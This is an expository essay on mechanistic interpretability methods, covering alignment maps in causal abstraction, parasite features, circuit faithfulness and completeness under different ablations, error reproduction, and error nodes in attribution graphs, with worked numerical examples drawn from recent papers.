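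The flexibility needed for a good match fell as training progressed. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, while one- and two-layer maps got there only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance on the task. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this makes the linear results trustworthy, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also observe that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task too.

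One of their results suggests testing a map on inputs that differ in kind from its training data. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the researchers trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. The map had apparently learned something specific to the training names, which testing only on more sentences of the same kind would not have revealed.

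A low score, on the other hand, may just mean that the search was not powerful enough. One algorithm for the same-or-different task copies the first input and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, although further experiments suggest that the network's activations do contain the first input. The team attributes the failure to a map that was too small.

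Researchers had a similar debate about probes, small models trained to read a variable off a network's activations. A complex probe may learn to compute the variable itself, while a simple one may miss a variable that is there. Proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its complexity alongside its accuracy, but none was generally accepted. The same trade-off arises in causal abstraction when choosing an alignment map, although the method had seemed to avoid it by intervening on the network. This is the "non-linear representation dilemma". The team advises using linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case.

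### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers have raised a version of this problem about computation in general. On an early view, a physical system implements a program if we can map the system's states to the program's states so that the sequences match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes implementation trivial. For example, a rock's exact physical state keeps changing. If we map its state in the first minute to A, in the second to B, and in the third to A again, then by this standard the rock has run a program that goes through the states A, B, A.

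David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementing a program requires more structure. A program's state usually has several components, and each should correspond to a separate part of the system. The parts must also influence one another as the components do, even in circumstances that never arose. The labels on the rock cover only one sequence of events, not what would have happened if one component had been different.

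Constructive abstraction similarly requires separate groups of neurons and interventions. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the 2025 theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the original ones. The high-level variables do correspond to separate parts with the right causal relations, but only after the translation defines those parts, and it may use the algorithm's answers to do so.

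Geiger and colleagues largely accept the result. On an interventionist view of causes, an explanation should show how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. The translation does both, because an experimenter can use the high-level model to choose interventions on the network, and they will have the predicted effects. If the aim is to explain a single, precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more anyone could demand.

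Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with a common intuition. In one possible circuit for the same-or-different task, a variable $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. A second variable, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches but has no effect on the output. One can define $B_1$ as $D_1$, and $B_2$ as 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. In these terms, the circuit compares each pair and then compares the results. But to change $B_1$ alone, an experimenter must both set $D_1$ and replace the function that computes $D_2$. Many people would deny that this circuit compares the pairs first. Geiger and colleagues suggest that these people actually doubt whether the two-step account is a good explanation, which is a stricter question than whether the circuit implements it.

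Researchers usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do elsewhere. They may also want to predict how further training will change it, and the tasks that interest them often have no precise boundaries. Suppose we explain a child's success at the task with shapes and faces by saying that she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. If she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the explanation is wrong or too broad.

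An arbitrary translation gives no reason to expect an algorithm to predict behaviour on new kinds of input. An algorithm can predict behaviour on arrows only if the system itself applies its variable for "same" or "different" to arrows, and a lookup table built from faces has no entries for them. Geiger and colleagues therefore expect good explanations to use states native to how the system works. They don't propose one class of maps for every case, and think the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task.

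The failure on new names supports this reply. But Geiger and colleagues report that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the bad maps, which makes those maps sound harder to learn than they were. The networks failed only on the algorithm that copies the first input. The other maps were quite learnable, even on networks with random weights, so we can't rely much on bad maps being hard to find.

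### Can linear maps mislead too?

The general theorem doesn't apply when the search is restricted to linear maps, but researchers had already raised doubts about such maps. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion" in experiments that swap activations along a chosen direction. Suppose one coordinate in a layer is +1 or −1 depending on some feature of the input but has no effect on the output. A second coordinate stays at 0 on ordinary inputs, but raising it would change the output.

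The base run is at (−1, 0) and the source run is at (1, 0). Swapping only the activations' component along the diagonal between the two coordinates moves the base run to (0, 1). This activates the second coordinate, which changes the output. The diagonal therefore seems to be a direction through which the feature controls the output, although the network never connects the feature to the output.

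Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in early 2024 that using a part of the network with no effect on the output isn't a fault in itself. For example, a network might store one number in two neurons but use only the first to compute its output. The direction that represents the number runs diagonally through both, so swapping values along that direction also changes the unused neuron, even though the variable is genuine. They also argued that some of the illusions might be artefacts of how Makelov's team evaluated the method. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the Makelov paper.

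*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider class of false matches that includes those illusions. It begins with a rule that English doesn't have, in which a singular subject's gender decides the verb's number, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". A competent language model should have no variable for this rule. Adding a neuron that holds −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but has no outgoing connections, would not change the model's behaviour. But an alignment map can pick out a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number. Replacing the value for "man" with the value for "woman" along that halfway direction then pushes the verb towards the plural.

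The paper calls the neuron's direction "discriminative" because it separates inputs by a feature, and calls the other direction "steering" because moving along it changes the output. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction and a steering direction that the model treats as unrelated. The paper concedes that "unrelated" is hard to define for a neural network, but offers two sufficient signs: the directions concern concepts that have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output.

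How strongly a map can join the two directions depends on its class. A rotation reads and writes along the same line. In the gender example, if the two runs start with the same steering value, changing −1 to +1 can therefore move the steering coordinate by at most 1, half the difference between the two values. A general linear map can read along one line and write along another, so it can move the steering coordinate by any amount.

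The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map will succeed. Besides the two directions, which must not coincide, it requires

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}>\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}.$$

Here one group of inputs lies above $+\delta_{\text{disc}}$ on the discriminative direction and the other lies below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a group. Once an activation passes $\pm\delta_{\text{steer}}$ on the steering direction, the output is fixed. Ordinary activations reach at most $\varepsilon_{\max}$ on the steering direction and stay at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ from the thresholds.

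The condition ensures that a swap between groups changes the output while a swap within a group doesn't. Suppose one group lies between 1 and 1.2 and the other between −1.2 and −1. Steering values are between 2 and 3 in size, and the thresholds are at ±1. The left side of the condition is then 1/0.2 = 5 and the right side is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so any amplification between 2 and 5 works. With an amplification of 3, a swap between groups moves the steering value by at least 6, enough to take −3 past +1. A swap within a group moves it by at most 0.6, which leaves the output unchanged.

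As stated, the theorem also seems to require that the model follow the algorithm without interventions, for the same reason that a random Pythia model could not strictly implement the naming algorithm. A normal model continues "the woman" with "is", and swapping "woman" for "woman" doesn't change that output. The false grammar rule is therefore not an exact abstraction, even if swaps between genders have the predicted effect. A second theorem in the paper shows that rotations can also find parasite features, under stricter conditions.

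### A false carry

The researchers looked for parasite features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated a whole layer and then applied a general linear function to just two of the new coordinates, and the researchers swapped one of those two. In a billion-parameter version of Pythia, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

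The gender rule is so implausible that the first result is unlikely to mislead anyone, but the second experiment tested a plausible explanation. Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, answers more than 99% of two-digit addition problems correctly. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that such a model might carry the one, as people do when they add in columns. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find a variable that does this, but searches using the more flexible maps found one.

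Sutter and colleagues moved the model's activations to points throughout the map's two-dimensional space and recorded the effect on the answer. One diagonal cleanly separated problems with a carry from those without, but all of them lay in a region where the answer didn't change. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. In the same test on a genuine feature, subject-verb number agreement, each input already lay in the region for its own output, as expected if the same direction records the feature and produces the effect.

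The team also removed the two coordinates to see whether the model needed them for addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. The coordinates therefore contribute little, although the drop is more than twice that margin. The researchers add that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model had ignored the coordinates. A further experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers used the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which carrying in column addition never does, so the amount came from the map.

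Despite this evidence, Llama may store a carry variable non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Finding it would take a more flexible map, but more flexibility also makes it easier to find a carry variable when Llama has none.

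## Does a circuit explain a behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off?

The searches described above start with a high-level model and look for its variables in the network. Many researchers instead look first for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that seems to produce some behaviour, and then try to work out what each component does. To test the circuit, they ablate the rest of the network and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

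A circuit can't run by itself, because its components take input from the parts of the network around it. To test whether an explanation can leave out most of the network, experimenters have to replace every activation they ablate with some value. The result depends on which value they choose, so the test is less direct than it looks.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

The first step is to choose a measurable behaviour. For example, a language model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The parents". The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. A common metric, $m$, is the logit of the right word minus the logit of the wrong one.

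Researchers then estimate how much each component contributes to $m$. Ablating components one at a time is slow in a large model, so some use a faster method based on the gradient, which measures how quickly $m$ changes when an activation changes slightly. They multiply the gradient by the difference between the component's activations on "The parents" and on "The parent", and keep the components with the highest scores. Others train an on/off switch for each component, with a penalty for every switch that stays on.

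Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the two standard scores for the result:

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{Completeness}=\frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average metric for the intact network, $m(C)$ is the average when everything outside the circuit is ablated, $m(\overline{C})$ is the average when only the circuit is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average when the whole network is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the score's name, a completeness of 0.

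Take, for example, the adding network where L3 holds x + y and L1 and L2 each hold half of z. Suppose the metric is the output on (4, 5, 6), and ablated neurons are set to the values they have on (1, 3, 5). The intact network outputs 15 and the fully ablated one outputs 9. If the proposed circuit is L3 and L1, ablating L2 gives 9 + 3 + 2.5 = 14.5, so faithfulness is 5.5/6, or 0.92. Ablating the circuit instead gives 4 + 2.5 + 3 = 9.5, so completeness is 0.5/6, or 0.08.

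When a network only adds up its parts, faithfulness and completeness always sum to 1, so completeness adds no information. It becomes useful when one part can replace another. Suppose L2 and L3 both hold x + y, L1 holds z, and the output is L1 plus the larger of L2 and L3. With L2 ablated, the circuit of L3 and L1 outputs 9 + 6 = 15, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. But with the circuit ablated, L2 still holds 9 and the output is 9 + 5 = 14. Completeness is 5/6, or 0.83, which shows that the circuit left out L2, a working duplicate of L3.

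### Ablation puts a false value in place of the rest

A researcher can leave L2 out of an explanation without claiming anything about it, but ablating L2 changes its value. In the network that splits z between L1 and L2, L2 holds 2.5 on the input (1, 3, 5), and the output is 9. Zero ablation changes the output to 6.5. Mean ablation over (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6) sets L2 to 2.75, which gives 9.25, and resampling its value from (4, 5, 6) sets it to 3, which gives 9.5.

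L2 is neither 0 nor 2.75 on either input. A resampled value is one that the neuron really takes, but in a different run. All three methods therefore idealize, because the score describes a network whose remainder is given values it doesn't have on that input. Strevens would accept such a falsehood if it made no difference to what is being explained. A high faithfulness score is evidence that one such falsehood made little difference on average, but another might have made more.

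The methods also remove different things. Suppose a neuron holds 10 on every input and the output depends on it. Mean ablation and resampling both leave it at 10, so a circuit can omit it and still score perfectly, whereas zero ablation would expose the omission. Resampling from a closely matched input removes even less. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model must remember whether a variable in a Python program is a set or a string. Each pair of matched prompts uses the same variable name. Copying activations from one prompt to the other leaves everything about the name unchanged, so the test can't detect that a circuit lacks the part that copies the name. In early experiments, good scores were easier to get on this test, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

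The choice of ablation can change a circuit's score considerably. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same circuits with mean ablation, with resampling, and with "optimal" ablation, which replaces activations with constants trained to keep the output close to the intact model's. In one task, GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. In the other, a four-layer transformer predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. For each task, the table gives the faithfulness of a circuit that researchers found by hand and of one found by an automated search called ACDC.

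| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, by hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Names, ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Arguments, by hand (8 heads) | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Arguments, ACDC (129 connections) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |

The circuit in the first row looks mediocre with resampling but nearly perfect with the other method. Resampling gives worse scores in the first three rows but not in the last, so one can't convert scores from one method to the other with a fixed adjustment.

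### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made circuits easier to isolate by training transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The team wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained on/off switches for the network's components to find the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance while every other component was fixed at its average value over the training data. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

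The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the researchers explain all of them. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, whether single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9.

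When the researchers ablated the circuits and left the rest of each network running, performance on the tasks fell sharply. But their most convincing evidence comes from testing a prediction on an intact network, because the result doesn't depend on any replacement value for ablated parts. In the circuit for choosing whether to close a list with one bracket or two, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If that is how the network tracks nesting, a long list should dilute the signal. The intact network did start closing nested lists with one bracket too few when the lists were long, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

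The ablation scores involve further idealizations. After removing the other components, the team rescaled and shifted the circuit's output logits to improve its performance, which they say may not be principled in general. In the bracket circuit, they also removed a second attention layer that amplified the signal, and strengthened the first to compensate. They had checked that the second layer's contribution was largely redundant, but they warn that widespread rescaling of this kind can hide real complexity.

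The paper also admits that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early results, even the condition that omitted components can take their values from any input was "much harder to satisfy than mean ablation". The researchers argue that they lose little by using averages, because if a circuit depends on an omitted component, giving that component an unnatural value should hurt performance much more often than help it. The method should therefore rarely make a circuit look better than it is. They add that averaging might remove variation the model needs, but cite the damage from ablating the circuits as partial reassurance.

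This defence is reasonable for omitted components that support the behaviour, but weaker for those that interfere with it. Holding the interfering components at their average can improve performance, while resampling them preserves some of the interference. This may partly explain why the stricter condition was harder to meet, although the paper doesn't investigate this.

A sparse network also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. The team has begun to train sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two networks' activations, but calls the results preliminary.

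### Two hundred neurons in an ordinary model

Arora and colleagues looked for small circuits in Llama 3.1, a model not trained to be sparse. Many researchers think individual neurons mix too many concepts to be useful, so they train sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero. The team compared neurons with autoencoder features on subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. In one kind, other words separate the subject from its verb, so "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". They chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. Under mean ablation, about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as the autoencoder features.

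The size of a circuit depends on what one counts as a unit. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of the model's MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately. These outputs mix the activations of the layers' neurons. Using the neuron activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller in the same model.

In the paper, a circuit can contain only units of the kind under study, and only those units can be ablated. When the units are MLP neurons, the attention heads keep running, so it would be misleading to say that 200 neurons produce the behaviour while the rest of the model is off. The score shows that 200 neurons are enough provided that attention works normally, which is a case of what Strevens calls frameworking.

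A list of neurons also leaves out how they are connected. In a separate test, the researchers started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and ablated connections between them as well. They needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to study one by one, although a person could study 200 neurons that way.

For a second task, the team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 with especially clear meanings and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. This is good evidence that those neurons influence the answer. However, the readable account leaves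 out the other 234 neurons, and the researchers did not ablate them to see whether the 23 are enough. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### A circuit that outperforms its network

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports a circuit that does much better than the whole language model at picking up a labelling rule from a prompt. The prompt lists sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after cheerful ones and "bar" after complaints, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. According to the paper, some attention heads store the type of each sentence at the label that follows it. At the new sentence, "reader" heads find the labels stored with a matching type and copy them. Other heads, called "brakes", make the most recent label less likely.

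The metric is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. The main model, Qwen3-4B, has 36 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in total. Gao and Gao kept the heads they had named and the late MLP layers, and replaced the outputs of the other heads only at the final position, where the model is about to answer. The rest of the prompt ran normally, so the labels still stored the right information.

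They first used averages from ordinary text as replacement values, which made the test useless because the margin was between −0.79 and −0.88 nats whether they kept the named heads, a random set of the same size or no heads. They then switched to values from prompts with the same two labels, which did separate good sets from random ones. Mixing prompts with different label pairs, a mistake they report making in an earlier version, shifted the results by up to a nat.

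The next table gives the margins under resampling, calculated from the reported changes. One set of prompts used short symbols such as "foo" as labels, and the other used rarer invented words such as "zorp".

| Heads kept | Margin, symbols | Margin, rare words |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set, about as large as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
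| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label, but neither of two ways of calculating the share gives about 60% for both. The faithfulness formula gives 59% for symbols (0.41/0.69) and 51% for rare words (0.48/0.95). Dividing the margins directly, without subtracting the baseline, gives 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words.

For the 189 heads, the formula gives

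$$\frac{1.44-(-0.14)}{0.55-(-0.14)}=\frac{1.58}{0.69}\approx 2.3$$

for symbols, and 2.21/0.95, also about 2.3, for rare words. This calculation borrows the "no heads" baseline from the test of the 79 heads. That seems safe, because both tests used the same prompts and kind of replacement, and their random sets gave almost identical results (0.65 and 0.98 nats below the intact model in one test, 0.64 and 0.98 in the other).

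The circuit scores above 1 because the heads it omits, on balance, reduce the right answer's margin. When Gao and Gao removed the remaining unnamed heads in two late groups of layers, the margin rose each time. Earlier, removing 24 of the heads they had named as brakes nearly tripled the margin, while removing 24 random heads added only 0.22 nats. The brakes are still useful, because without them the model favours whichever label appeared last.

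A faithfulness of 2.3 is therefore not better than 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) scores circuits by unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and 1. By that measure the 189 heads score 1.3, which is worse than the 79 heads (0.4 to 0.5) and even worse than keeping no heads at all (exactly 1). Gao and Gao call the larger circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That is fair if it means that the circuit includes everything in those layers that the model needs to find the right label, but the circuit does not reproduce how strongly the model prefers that label.

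A faithfulness score of exactly 1 can hide the same problem. Suppose the intact network has a margin of 10, where the circuit contributes 10, one omitted part adds 3, and another subtracts 3. If these contributions add up linearly, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0, both ideal. Yet editing either omitted part could change the margin by 3, which a reader couldn't predict from the circuit alone.

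### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

An average over many prompts reveals little about the unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues (2024) with distinguishing how well a circuit performs a task from how well it reproduces the model. These differ when the model is wrong, because a circuit that explains the model should then be wrong in the same way. Zhang's team therefore measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

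On the names task under mean ablation, four circuits from different methods agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The hand-found circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors despite its faithfulness of 0.956. A circuit can miss most errors and still score this high because errors are rare, with the model making 225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts.

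Resampling lowered this circuit's faithfulness to 0.644 but raised its agreement on errors to 40.6%. The higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit captured the cause of the errors better. With only two names to choose from, a circuit that gets more answers wrong will also match more of the model's errors by chance.

The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits preserve them less often than correct answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Google's Gemma 2 gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Giving errors more weight in the search for a circuit for a task involving names raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7%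 to 91.0%.

One possible explanation for the gap between errors and correct answers is that models mostly err on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. To check this, the team compared the errors with correct answers that were equally close. For Llama 3.1 on the science questions, this removed the gap. A circuit with 2% of the connections preserved 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of the errors. On the names task, the gap remained for every circuit. There were also exceptions where the gap was reversed, including a circuit for the argument task that reproduced a slightly larger share of the model's errors than of its correct answers.

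Adding to a circuit can reproduce most of the missing errors. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add to the hand-found names circuit, allowing each to act only at particular positions in the sentence. With 63 additions, the circuit's agreement with the full model on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions and biasing the output towards the wrong name both did less well. In some cases, the restored heads changed which name the circuit's own heads looked up. The original circuit had omitted influences that rarely decide the answer but account for many of the model's mistakes.

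Whether this counts against the original circuit depends on what the circuit was meant to explain. Craver and Kaplan would say that an explanation of why the model picks the right name can be complete without the heads that sometimes lead it to the wrong one. But a researcher who wants to diagnose a failure needs those heads, and a high average faithfulness score does not show that they are missing. Zhang and colleagues propose error reproduction as a necessary test but do not claim that it is sufficient.

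### Would another search find the same circuit?

Wu and colleagues studied how much the circuit found by a search varies with the sample of prompts. For each of three simple tasks, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. Earlier work had found that EAP-IG, a leading search method, can give quite different circuits for different samples of the same kind of prompt.

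The team traces part of this instability to how EAP-IG scores connections. It changes the input gradually from one prompt to its counterpart, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.1 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 10, and from 0.1 to 1 in the second, when the gradient is 1. EAP-IG scores it 5.5 × 1 = 5.5, but its actual effect is 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.9. The method would therefore wrongly rank it above a connection with an effect of 3.

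The new method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in that step, which gives 1.9. Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by the effect of patching each one, and that EAP-IG can fail to do so. In their experiments, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were comparably faithful. Some of the disagreement between searches therefore comes from the search method, and better methods can reduce it. Rewording the prompts also changes the circuit, and a better search can't fix that.

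Wu and colleagues also defend circuits with very poor faithfulness scores on individual prompts, arguing that most extreme scores arise because the intact model's own effect is small, and are largely harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the intact model's. If the model shifts a probability by 0.01 and the circuit shifts it by 0.05, faithfulness is 5, although the circuit is off by only 0.04. A circuit that shifts it by 0.6 where the model shifts it by 0.8 gets a much better score, 0.75, but is off by 0.2. The argument doesn't account for the 189-head circuit, which overshoots the intact model's margin by about 0.9 and 1.3 nats, more than the margin itself.

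A more basic worry is that there might be no single explanation for even a perfect search to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks so small that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many parts of the network computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For any one of these circuits, they found several ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps, all consistent with the activations.

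Starting from a high-level model didn't yield a unique explanation. The team tested two algorithms for XOR, and each had an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% in several places in the network. The team calls such explanations incompatible because they describe different computations while answering the same question at the same level of simplification. Philosophers who accept several explanations of one phenomenon usually mean explanations that serve different purposes, so their pluralism doesn't resolve this conflict. The result is also a difficulty for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has one ideal explanation, since the usual tests would not single it out.

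The small scale may exaggerate the problem. XOR has four possible inputs, each with one of two answers, so any part of the network can compute one of only 16 functions, and it isn't surprising that many parts compute the same one. A circuit in a language model has to match the model on far more inputs, but researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the candidate circuits and would probably miss most of the others that match.

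Some apparently rival explanations are parts of the same one. In the adding network whose output uses the larger of two copies of x + y, L1 and L2 form a perfectly faithful circuit, and so do L1 and L3. Each circuit implies that setting its own copy to zero would change the answer, but in the intact network neither change has any effect, because the output uses the other copy. Only the circuit with all three neurons scores as complete. Completeness scores don't help to choose between several interpretations of the same neurons, or between different algorithms that all pass the interchange test.

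Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. Those who think understanding requires a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. As with the flexible alignment maps, accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the network is enough only for inputs and interventions like those already tested. For others, two explanations with perfect scores may give different predictions.

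## Can the omitted part be accounted for?

The remainder is everything in a network that an explanation leaves out. Ablation gives it values it doesn't normally have. Researchers have also tried to account for the remainder without explaining it. They can record its effect on one input as an error term, prove a limit on the harm it can do, or replace it with something simpler and measure what changes. The claims they can then make depend largely on whether they consider the remainder's average effect or its worst possible effect.

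### A hundred small terms

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a network answers yes when a score is above zero, and yes is always the right answer. One component, which researchers understand, adds 5 to the score on every input. A hundred others, which nobody understands, each add 0.1 or −0.1, depending on the input.

If the signs are independent and equally likely, the small terms mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. The network gives a wrong answer only if at least 75 of the hundred terms are negative, which happens on about three inputs in ten million. But in the worst case all hundred terms are negative, and the score is 5 − 10 = −5. Someone who knows only the maximum size of each term can't rule this out on any input, so the highest accuracy they can guarantee is 0%.

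The gap widens as the number of terms grows, because the typical sum grows with the square root of that number and the worst case grows in proportion to it:

| Number of small terms | Typical size of their sum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 250 |

With 25 terms, the explained component outweighs even the worst case, so the guarantee is 100%.

The average is reassuring only if the terms are independent. Suppose the hundred terms usually cancel but all turn negative together on one input in 1,000. A random sample of 300 inputs then has a 74% chance of containing no such input. People who haven't explained the terms have little basis for ruling this out. The worst case, by contrast, may be too pessimistic, because it may assume a combination of terms that no input produces.

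### Carrying the remainder along as an error term

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's attribution graphs, which diagram how a language model arrives at its next word on a single prompt. The researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive, and many respond to a recognisable concept. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

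Replacing the MLP layers with the features gives a "replacement model" that is not very accurate. For an 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features produced the same most likely next word as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test left out easy cases by including only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To close the gap on a particular prompt, they calculate the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the features' approximation of it, and add that difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where the model moves information from, and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. The corrected model then matches the original's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt. The graph shows the differences as error nodes, which have arrows to later features and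 to the output but none leading in, so a reader can see what the unexplained part affects but not what produces it.

On an input where the hundred small terms add up to 0.8, such a graph would show a contribution of 5 from the known component and 0.8 from an error node. This would be exactly right, but it would provide no information about the sum of the small terms on the next input.

Two scores measure how heavily a graph relies on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or from the words of the prompt, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from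 another error node. Completeness is a weighted average of 80% and 75%, while the replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, because error nodes contribute at both steps.

Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder. For a simpler design with a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. These scores may not be averages, because the table that lists them links to graphs of one example prompt. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the simpler design. If 80% of the influence is accounted for at each step, the fraction accounted for over 2.3 steps is 0.8<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 0.60. The same calculation for the simpler design gives 0.78<sup>3.7</sup>, or about 0.40. This rough check suggests that the cross-layer design gets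 its better replacement score mainly from shorter paths.

Shorter paths can also make a graph less faithful. In one example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark activate each other in a chain across several layers, and the cross-layer graph collapses the Copenhagen features into the first layer. The researchers acknowledge that if the original model contains such a chain, their graph misrepresents it. A graph can therefore score higher on accounting for the remainder while describing the steps less accurately.

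### What pruning costs

Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of arrows. The researchers therefore prune the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output, and count the influence of pruned nodes as error. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, they report the following:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
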